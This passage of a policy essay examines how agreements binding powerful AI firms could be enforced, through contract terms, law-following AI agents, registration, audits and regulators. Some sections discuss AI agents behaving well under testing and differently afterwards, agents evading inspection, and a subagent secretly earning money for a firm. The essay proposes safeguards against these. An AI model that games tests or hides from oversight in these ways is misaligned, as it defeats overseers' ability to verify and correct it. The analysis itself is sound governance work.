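Two of them concern the choice of court and governing law. The authors want courts with a wide reach and a stable, effective system of enforcement. These aims can conflict. The courts of the firm's home country can reach most of its assets, but that country's government is also the one most likely to depend on the firm. A small neutral country may have excellent judges, but the firm may have no assets there for them to seize. Naming several possible courts is a sensible compromise, though the firm may sue first in whichever one suits it best.

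The third is to give the distributor an ownership stake. Besides a share of the profits, this usually gives the distributor some right to inspect the company's records, so it can ask questions before it has enough evidence to sue for breach.

The fourth is to make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees. If the firm pays only after it loses, the distributor still has to find the money to bring the case, and a firm that refuses to pay the windfall will probably refuse to pay the fees too. The firm should therefore put the money in an independent fund when it signs the agreement, or soon after.

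A fund of $1 billion, about 0.2% of one year's bill, could make the firm much less likely to win. In the earlier contest, the distributor had $10 million and the firm spent as much as was worthwhile. The firm won 34% of the time when *a*, the effect of spending on the odds, was 0.2, and 86% of the time when it was 0.5. Against $1 billion, those chances fall to 16% and 46%. A law firm or investor could add to the fund later.

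The fifth is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. This is the hardest to check, and it comes up again in agreements between rival firms.

### Borrowing from lenders

Lenders have long experience of trusting companies with money for decades, and a distributor could copy their methods. Loan agreements contain "covenants", promises about how the borrower will behave until it repays the loan. The borrower might have to produce audited accounts by a fixed date each year, keep its legal home in a particular country, and cover the lender's losses if something goes wrong.

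The accounts covenant would help most against concealment. A distributor may struggle to prove that the firm hid a subsidiary's profits, but it can easily prove that no audited accounts arrived on 31 March. The contract could treat missing accounts as a breach in themselves and let the distributor appoint its own auditor at the firm's expense.

Naming one organisation as the recipient makes a lawsuit easier to coordinate, but gives the firm a single target to corrupt or take over. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using several trusts in different countries, with a way to cut off any that becomes corrupt. They also discuss "contract plaintiffs", outsiders with a contractual right to sue a charity's managers for neglecting its purpose. Such a plaintiff could challenge a distributor that settled a $488 billion claim for $5 billion.

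The most ambitious step would be to turn the right to payment into a security that investors can buy and sell. The distributor could sell part of it and spend the money on charity straight away. The buyers, perhaps including banks and pension funds, would have their own financial reasons to make the firm pay.

Argentina's bonds show how persistent such investors can be. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most bondholders eventually accepted much less than they were owed, but the American hedge fund Elliott Management bought some of the bonds cheaply and sued for the full amount. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Elliott gained more leverage when a New York judge barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid Elliott, and barred banks from helping Argentina get around the order.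 Argentina settled in 2016, after a change of president.

So tradable debt can attract investors willing to pursue a sovereign state around the world for years. But the judge's order worked because Argentina wanted to borrow again, and a firm with a windfall might not need to borrow. The money would also go to the investors instead of the public, and politicians may be less willing to help a hedge fund than a charity.

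### O'Keefe's terms for rival firms

An agreement between rivals needs different terms, because each firm worries about what the other's AI agents will do. For firms X and Y, which want to share profits and keep common safety standards, *Law-Following AI 3* proposes six terms:

1. Every sufficiently advanced AI agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from must be law-following.
2. Each firm may have a neutral third party inspect the other's agents and how the other developed them. The inspector must keep what it learns confidential.
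3. Each firm must instruct its agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
4. Each firm must generally make its agents give full effect to the agreement.
5. In a dispute between the firms, neither may use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology.
6. If a term is ambiguous, the reading that puts more constraints on the agents and their owners wins.

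The words "benefits from" in the first term would cover the subagent that secretly earned money for Y's shareholders, even if Y claimed never to have used it. The third term is needed because breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and contract law doesn't automatically bind a party's agents. An agent designed to obey the law might therefore decide that Y could break the agreement and pay damages, unless it had also been told to treat the agreement as binding on itself.

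A neutral inspector can tell X whether Y's agents meet the standard without revealing how Y built them. But Y could retrain or replace an agent after the inspection, so the inspector would need continuing access and a way to confirm which version Y was using. Y would probably find this intrusive, though it would have the same right to have X's agents inspected.

The rule on ambiguity stops Y from searching the text for a permissive reading, but it gives X a reason to search for restrictive ones. If X found a phrase that could be read to ban half of Y's products, the rule would favour X's reading, though a court would probably resist an absurd result. O'Keefe accepts that the agreement would probably not be watertight and claims only that it would give both firms much better assurance than they would otherwise have.

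### How would anyone verify equal access?

The fifth term guards against a firm that builds an AI "super-lawyer" and keeps it to itself. O'Keefe does not explain how anyone would check that access was equal, and it could be unequal in several ways.

An inspector could compare the digital fingerprints of the model files to confirm that both sides have identical copies. But if X can afford to run 100 copies and Y runs a million, Y can test far more arguments. Y may also have trained its copy on private legal files or connected it to better tools. If X uses the model on Y's computers, Y might read X's strategy. A neutral data centre that gave each side the same model, tools and computing power would solve most of these problems.

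It would not show what Y was doing elsewhere. Y could run a better model in secret and have human lawyers present its ideas as their own. The brief would look much like any other, so X could prove a breach only with evidence from Y's records or employees. A total ban would also be impractical, since lawyers already use AI for ordinary research.

Guaranteeing X a minimum level of help may be more practical than verifying Y's restraint. X would receive a capable model and a fixed amount of computing power before any dispute, with regular updates. An independent host would keep them running if Y stopped cooperating. The sides would still be unequal, but X might not need equality if legal spending has diminishing returns. Preferably, a third company would supply the model so that Y could not slant it. A distributor under a Windfall Clause would need much the same arrangement.

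### Leaving decisions for later

O'Keefe points out in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that even careful drafters may not know which future will arrive, what the possible futures are, or what it would be like to live in them. By 2060, for example, a firm might reward its owners with computing power and never record it as profit. A contract written in 2026 to cover profit would then miss the windfall if it were read literally.

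He recommends postponing some decisions until more is known, but setting limits on them now. The simplest tool is an option. The firm could give the distributor the right to buy shares at today's price at any time in the next forty years, and the distributor would use it only if the shares rose in value. An option is limited because its holder can only accept or decline the terms already set.

Drafters can also use broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable safety precautions. Courts enforce these if they have something to measure a party's conduct against. An American court upheld a publisher's promise to market books with professional skill because it could look at what other publishers did. Another refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on a renewal because it had no way to measure those efforts. The lack of a comparison could become a serious problem if one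 AI firm outgrows all the others, because courts could then compare the firm only with its own past practice.

Contract law excuses a party when an unexpected event destroys a basic assumption of the agreement. A firm might argue that transformative AI was such an event. This argument should usually fail against a Windfall Clause, which was written for that event. Courts also rarely excuse a party just because a bargain has become expensive. In one standard example, a shipowner must still deliver a cargo when the closure of the Suez Canal lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. The argument is stronger against a safety agreement, because changes in the technology might make its restrictions pointless. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating which changes will not excuse the firm.

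The parties could instead agree to renegotiate if circumstances change. O'Keefe warns that this works badly when one side has become much stronger, and a duty to negotiate is not usually a duty to agree. He suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if the talks fail. That would discourage a firm from stalling, provided the penalty was lawful and somebody could collect it.

The last tool is to let an outsider decide disputes. An expert can settle a technical question quickly, a standing panel can follow the agreement for years, and an arbitrator can hold something close to a private trial. An arbitrator's award is easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to recognise such awards, with limited exceptions. If the firm ignores an expert's decision, the distributor normally needs a further judgment or award before it can collect.

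### Why the decision-maker becomes a target

Anyone with this power is worth corrupting. Suppose an expert has to decide whether a tenth of the firm's $5 trillion counts as profit. At the 20% rate, the decision is worth $100 billion a year. Parties often choose experts because their decisions are hard to appeal, but this also makes a corrupt decision hard to reverse. Courts can overturn a decision for fraud or bias, but the distributor has to prove it.

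If the original contract names the expert, the firm has decades to win them over, and the expert may die or retire before they are needed. O'Keefe recommends naming an organisation that will choose someone when a dispute arises. The firm could then try to influence the organisation, but it would have less time to influence an expert chosen at random from a large international pool shortly before the hearing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest protections for people who distribute the windfall, such as recruiting them from different countries and having a procedure to remove anyone who becomes corrupt. These would also suit the people who rule on disputes about the windfall.

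Their own plan leaves a decision of this kind to an independent body, which a signatory could ask to replace the Clause with an appropriate tax, to avoid paying twice for the same purpose. If a friendly government taxed the firm's profit at 2% and the body accepted that tax as a substitute, the firm would pay $100 billion instead of $488 billion. The contract should at least require any replacement tax to raise a similar amount.

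### Which devices work against which escape

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each device would work against each of the four routes of escape. "None" means little or no direct help.

| Device | Winning or outlasting a case | Influencing officials | Hiding the breach | Refusing to obey | Does it need a working court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A return promise and a deed | Removes one defence | None | None | None | Yes |
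| Higher interest | Makes delay costly | None | Raises the eventual bill | Raises the debt, not the chance of collecting it | Yes |
| Group-wide profits and limits on asset sales | Closes known gaps | None | Makes moving profits less useful | None | Yes |
| Regular accounts and notice of sales | Simplifies the claim | None | Strong, if the auditors are honest | None | Yes, if the firm stops reporting |
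| A legal fund paid in advance | Strong | Pays for lawyers to expose it | Pays for investigators | Pays for claims abroad | Yes |
| Several courts, or arbitration | Mixed, since the firm can choose too | The firm must influence more people | None | Reaches more assets | Yes, wherever the assets are |
| Ordinary shares issued early | Leaves less to argue about | None | Gives some right to inspect records | The firm must cheat other shareholders too | Yes, to protect shareholders' rights |
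| A tradable right to payment | Attracts rich claimants | Creates more opponents | Gives investors a reason to watch | Attracts persistent creditors | Yes |
| Guaranteed access to AI | Narrows the gap | Some help in answering persuasive arguments | Helps search records | None | Only to restore access |
| Inspected law-following agents | Less chance of false evidence | Agents refuse to bribe or threaten | Agents refuse to commit fraud | Agents refuse to help | Not for each refusal, but yes if the firm replaces them |
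| A later decision-maker | Fills gaps in the text | Creates a new target | None | None | Yes, to enforce the decision |

Almost every device for keeping an agreement enforceable depends on a court somewhere. Even shares and bank deposits that the distributor already holds are legal rights that a court may have to protect. Spreading them across several countries helps, because the firm would have to defeat more than one legal system.

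The measures that depend least on a future lawsuit are the ones the firm completes before it becomes powerful. It can pay into a legal fund, issue shares and submit its agents to inspection while it still needs investors and customers. It can't pay out a windfall it hasn't earned, so most of the $488 billion will remain a promise until the year it falls due.

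## What courts, regulators and legislatures could do

A legislature can bind every firm in its territory, not just those that have signed a contract. It can also regulate the AI agents that do a firm's work, so that the firm has fewer ways to break the law.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey those duties. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse illegal orders. The proposal is meant for agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

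Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, which is feasible for a speed limit but close to hopeless for a rule against negligence. Language models can read the rule itself, so an agent could look up the relevant statutes and cases, follow later changes and consult a human lawyer about hard questions. Early evidence was mixed. On a benchmark called LegalBench, GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them only 59% of the time. Models have improved greatly since.

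An agent would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and care much less about jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, because people must do so whenever the law is unclear.

Contract law is not on this short list, so an agreement would still need a term like O'Keefe's requiring agents to treat it as binding. Even without that term, a law-following agent would refuse to help with much of what a firm might do after missing a payment under a Windfall Clause, such as falsifying its accounts or bribing a witness.

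The authors are most confident about agents that exercise government power, for example by issuing subpoenas, reading tax records or flying military drones. They are unsure when private firms should face the same requirement, because it could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. That uncertainty matters most here, because a bound firm is a private firm.

Law-following AI agents in government would still help enforce judgments. If they did the work of the US Marshals Service, a president who wanted to protect the firm could not simply order them to ignore a court. However, the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that would sometimes reject the president's interpretation.

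### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would make an AI agent only a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights, unlike a company, which is a legal person with both. The law already separates rights from duties when it protects small children without holding them to an adult's duties. O'Keefe and colleagues also compare an agent to a knife. Although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder.

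Many laws apply only to someone with a particular state of mind, such as an intent to deceive, and people disagree about whether AI systems have such states. A court could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions, the information it had and the reasoning it wrote out, much as courts infer human intent from circumstances. Or a legislature could remove the state-of-mind requirement for AI agents. A fraud law changed in this way would apply to an agent if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

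Some countries already impose duties on things that are not legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. Each has its own tax identity and its own pool of assets, and needs a regulator's permission to operate. An AI agent could have a similar structure, with a human or corporate representative and a separate fund from which a court could take damages. A major retraining would require a new review.

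This structure could also help a firm limit its liability. If the firm put $1 billion in the agent's fund and the agent did $100 billion of damage, the firm might argue that it owed nothing more. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the agent's duties to add to those of its developer and user, and a statute would have to make this explicit.

### Testing agents before release

Kolt sees three problems with relying on punishment to control AI agents themselves. Developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money, people may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. Punishing the firm works only if someone can prove the violation. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents in high-stakes roles to pass a test before anyone may deploy them.

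They leave the details to later research. In a simple version, testers would give the agent a set of tasks for an imaginary company, some of which it could complete only by breaking the law. One task might be to prepare accounts that leave out a subsidiary's $40 billion profit. The regulator would measure how often the agent refused illegal tasks and how often it wrongly refused lawful ones, and set a minimum standard for each. A failed test would disqualify an agent, much as governments already bar people with certain criminal convictions from sensitive jobs.

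Private firms might face lighter rules, such as a duty to publish which laws their agents follow and how reliably they do so. The law could also make a lawless agent less useful. Courts could let people cancel contracts that such an agent induced them to sign. Even a firm that can afford almost any fine would then struggle to do business. Congress could declare an official act void if the agent responsible never passed the test, and government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked a certificate.

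### Objections to law-following AI

An agent that serves a German customer for a Texan company from a Norwegian data centre may face conflicting laws. Hernandez Delgado objects that treating law as a stable standard ignores such conflicts. A firm could exploit them by basing its agents in a country that favoured it, much as Standard Oil moved its holdings to New Jersey. Lawmakers could limit this by applying their core laws to any agent that does business in their country, wherever its owner is based. The firm could then escape those laws only by giving up that market.

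Laws can also be unjust or out of date. An agent that followed an autocrat's laws could be a powerful tool of repression, and O'Keefe and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved. But without a legal standard, an AI company's employees would choose the agent's values. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of imposing its politics on users. Democratic laws at least come from elected legislatures, and independent courts can review them. This argument is weak if the firm has captured the legislature, because the firm's agents would then apply a statute that cancelled its debts.

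When the law is unclear, an AI agent could follow its own interpretation or predict what a court would decide. Its own interpretation might be eccentric. Predicting rulings would tie the agent to the courts' interpretation, but a court might rule for the firm because the firm had bribed the judge or hidden the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid the agent to consider such possibilities or count on a presidential pardon. Some questions about the executive branch's powers will probably never reach a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict.

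Law-following agents may also search harder for loopholes, since a loophole lets them serve their principal without breaking the law. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording does not forbid. An agent trained on the spirit of the law would have to judge the purpose of each rule, which brings back the disputes about values that law-following was supposed to avoid. This second problem may be overstated, because judges routinely infer a statute's purpose from its text and history. Loopholes are a more serious worry in contracts, since a distributor cannot close a gap in the text as a legislature can.

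Kolt considers whether agents could adopt what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". People who take this view treat legal rules as standards for their own conduct, rather than merely calculating the penalty for breaking them. Such an agent might respect the purpose of a rule, but Kolt says it is an open question whether developers can build one.

Nobody knows how to make AI systems follow rules reliably, even if everyone agreed on the rules. Hernandez Delgado objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why laws should be easier to instil than values. The danger is "performative compliance", where an agent behaves well under test and differently afterwards. Researchers have found that models can often recognise a test and change their behaviour. Volkswagen's emissions software did the same, but engineers had to program it to do so, whereas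 a model may learn this in training.

Even an agent that refuses 99.9% of illegal orders has a 63% chance of obeying at least one if a firm gives it 1,000, assuming that each attempt is independent. But the refusals would be useful evidence against the firm if the agent had to record them in a log that the firm could not alter.

Hernandez Delgado suggests monitoring agents after release and using a benchmark to detect whether their behaviour changes between settings. Kolt suggests having AI systems evaluate one another, and requiring the documents that guide a model's behaviour to steer it more explicitly towards obeying the law. When he wrote, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models did not include legal compliance among its absolute rules. These measures might fail, but human employees also break the law, and agents that refuse most illegal orders would still make it harder for a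 firm to run a secret scheme.

The firm might also submit a law-following model for testing and sell it to the public, but use a lawless one for its own accounts and legal work, where no customer would see it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could ban even possessing a lawless agent, and that chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents. The firm's existing chips would lack that feature, so inspectors would need to make surprise visits to its data centres and check which models were running. To avoid them, the firm would need a secret data centre, and large ones are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But a small model might be enough to falsify accounts, and the firm could run one almost anywhere.

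### Current law and its penalties

As of December 2026, the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States do not require private firms to use law-following agents. Kolt notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But they mainly require developers to explain how they manage such risks.

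| Law | Dates | Main duties of leading developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Keep technical documents; for the riskiest models, assess risks and report serious incidents | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
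| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. A published safety plan is worth little if nobody checks it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want independent or government auditors to check whether a firm's plan is adequate and whether the firm follows it. These audits would not enforce private promises, but the results could give a rival evidence that the firm had broken a safety agreement.

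The fines are small compared with what a firm might gain. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €100 billion breaks the EU rules and gains €10 billion by releasing a model months before its rivals. The maximum fine is €3 billion. Even if detection and payment are certain, so that *q* in the compliance condition is 1, the firm still gains €7 billion. The breach becomes unprofitable only if lost business and other sanctions cost the firm more than €7 billion. If the firm has only a 50% chance of being fined, those losses would have to exceed €8.5 billion.

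Fast growth makes the fine even less of a deterrent. If the firm's turnover doubles every year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1.5% of this year's. The American penalties are fixed sums, so a firm that gained $10 billion would need to commit 10,000 violations of SB 53 before the maximum penalties matched its gain. Governments can still sue under older laws, as California has done in its case against OpenAI.

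A regulator's power over the product matters more than the fine. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the firm in the example makes 20% of its sales in the EU and almost all of that revenue is profit. Each month off the European market would then cost it about €1.7 billion, so a little over four months would cancel the €7 billion it has left after the fine. The Commission would not have to collect any money, and outsiders could easily see whether the model was still on sale.

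The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, which makes a breach easier to prove. An early court order to stop a dangerous training run is more useful than any later fine. Courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, but if its systems run hospitals, a threat to dissolve it is less believable than a threat to order the withdrawal of one model.

### The White House accord

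On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

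The accord therefore lacks the middle step of the enforcement chain. An auditor might discover that a company had broken its promise, but no court could order the company to keep it. If the auditor's findings became public, customers and investors could still react. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might also face a claim for deceiving consumers. Congress could turn the accord into law, and the companies would find it awkward to argue that terms they had already signed were unworkable.

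### Registering models and agents

Regulators cannot withdraw a model they do not know about. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that developers should have to register their most advanced models with the national government. They would disclose in confidence how much data and computing power they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

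Business customers would do much of the enforcement. A company that bought AI services would face penalties if it failed to check the model's registration, as employers already do if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The check might happen automatically each time the company used the model. If the government suspended the registration, every customer would have to stop using the model at once.

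This would remove one of a dominant firm's main protections, which is that each customer prefers to leave a boycott to others. If the government hesitated to cut off customers who had no good substitute, it could start by forbidding the firm to take new customers. Hadfield leaves open whether registration should cover models that a firm uses only internally. It should cover a bound firm's internal models, because the firm could use them to hide a breach.

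Hadfield found no registration system specifically for AI in the United States, although China had one for algorithms and chatbots. New York has since required developers to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

She would also register AI agents so that people can find someone to sue. The register would link each agent to an owner, and businesses would have to check it before dealing with the agent, as with the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose. This would do little against agents that break into computer systems, because they don't need their victims' agreement. It would work better against a subagent that secretly earns money for a firm's shareholders, because the subagent needs customers and a bank.

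Governments may not know enough about AI to write detailed safety rules. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would let private regulators write them. A government would set a goal, such as ensuring that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon, and license several companies to work out how to achieve it. Each AI developer would choose one of these companies as its regulator, and the government could cancel the licence of any regulator whose methods failed. But if one developer paid most of the fees, the private regulators might compete to please it, and the government would need enough expertise of its own to notice.

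### Evaluators and independent AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators might see a forbidden training run while it could still be stopped.

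The value of evaluators depends on who can dismiss them and who decides what they may examine. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research covered after the Hugging Face attack. A statute could instead give evaluators a right of entry, pay them from a levy on all developers and let them report directly to a regulator.

Employees who report broken agreements need protection too. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53 adds protection only for employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Older California law protects anyone who reports a violation of the law, but breaking a private agreement may not count as a violation. An accountant who reported that a firm was underpaying the distributor might therefore have no clear protection unless the firm had also committed fraud.

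O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will eventually need help from AI they trust to judge what advanced AI systems are doing. Courts could get some of that help by running publicly available models on their own computers, as Hugging Face did. To catch biases from training, a court could use models from several unrelated developers and have a person examine any question on which the models disagreed.

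Publicly available models may be much weaker than the ones a firm keeps for itself. A legislature could require leading developers to deposit their newest models with an independent body that lends them to courts. A developer might deposit a copy slanted in its own favor, so a court hearing a case against that developer should use its rivals' models.

A levy of 0.1% on the firm's $5 trillion profit in the 2060 example would raise $5 billion a year for this work. Finding staff may be harder. Winter and Bullock report that private companies can offer AI experts many times what a government pays. They think Britain's AI Security Institute has far too little funding, even though it has about ten times as much as its American counterpart.

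### Preparing before the capability arrives

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this capacity now because doing so takes years. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that its military uses will make some regulation unavoidable. But they also think nobody can yet predict its risks well enough to write detailed rules. They would therefore postpone most strict rules and spend heavily on collecting information, testing models and hiring experts. They think the stakes would justify paying for a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

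California's SB 1047 shows the problem with writing detailed rules into law early. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold, which a regulator could have done much faster.

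But by Powell's logic, a legislature that expects the firm to become too powerful to regulate should act now. Conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock support, would partly address this concern. A legislature could pass a law now that applied only to a firm whose profits exceeded 1% of gross world product. The law would cost developers almost nothing today, so they would have less reason to oppose it.

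Once the firm reached the threshold, it could try to have the law repealed. Repeal would usually be harder than blocking a new bill, because it requires passing a federal law, which is difficult in the United States. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. But a firm that controlled Congress could still get the law repealed.

### The danger of perfect enforcement

A government that can enforce the law against a firm with transformative AI may also be able to enforce it against everyone else. Kolt warns that AI could enable "perfect enforcement", in which authorities discover and punish even the smallest offence.

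Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit 200 times a year, the police catch one offence in 1,000, and the fine is $200. The driver pays an average of $40 a year. If AI caught every offence, the driver would owe $40,000 a year under the same statute. Legislators would have to reconsider penalties that had been tolerable only because people rarely paid them.

People also change unjust laws by breaking them openly. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would end this kind of protest, and might punish people before they could challenge a law in court. Whoever controlled the AI could decide which laws to enforce and against whom, and an authoritarian government could use it to crush dissent. If a government rented its enforcement system from the firm it was trying to bind, the system might fail to catch that firm's offences even if it caught all others.

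O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following AI to reduce surveillance, because police would have less reason to watch agents that refuse to break the law. They are probably right about surveillance of the agents themselves. But if people did almost everything through agents that refused every illegal request, the law would be enforced almost perfectly without any police. Requiring agents to follow only the most important laws would leave people more freedom to disobey the rest.

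Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments could abuse them. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to misuse powers intended for wars and foreign adversaries. But a government might quickly need the same powers against a truly dangerous firm. They prefer to build abilities such as safety testing, which would do little to help a government oppress its citizens.

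### Dividing the power to enforce

One way to limit the government is to restrict the AI it may use. Winter and Bullock suggest testing whether AI systems refuse illegal orders, and forbidding officials to use any that perform badly. Someone other than those officials would have to run the tests, because officials who ran them could lower the standard when they wanted a more obedient system.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could, by reinterpreting one law, change how every law-following AI agent in the country behaves. They suggest that three judges chosen at random from around the country hear such cases first. American courts already use three-judge panels for some election disputes.

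*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power more broadly, with checks and balances among the people, the state, enterprises and the most advanced AI systems. It treats AI as a separate power because some systems now shape important decisions in ways that no single person fully controls. A bound firm could misuse this idea by blaming its AI for a breach that the firm profited from. But lawmakers need not treat AI as a separate power to adopt the paper's other main proposal, which is to spread authority among many public bodies, as a federal constitution does.

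More checks on the state can also protect the firm. Suppose three independent bodies vote on whether to suspend a firm's model. Each has a 20% chance of opposing a justified suspension because of the firm's influence, and a 10% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

| Votes needed to suspend | Chance of a justified suspension going ahead | Chance of an unjustified suspension going ahead |
|---|---|---|
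| One of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| Three of three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes works well here because the three bodies make their mistakes independently. To keep those mistakes independent, each body should take advice from a different AI model. The government of the day should control no more than one of the bodies, because with two it could shield a friendly firm or punish a hostile one by itself.

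In an emergency, a second vote might take too long, so the law could let one body suspend a model for two weeks. The suspension would then end unless another body agreed to extend it. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market lasted about three weeks, so under this rule it would have needed a second body's approval to continue past the second week.
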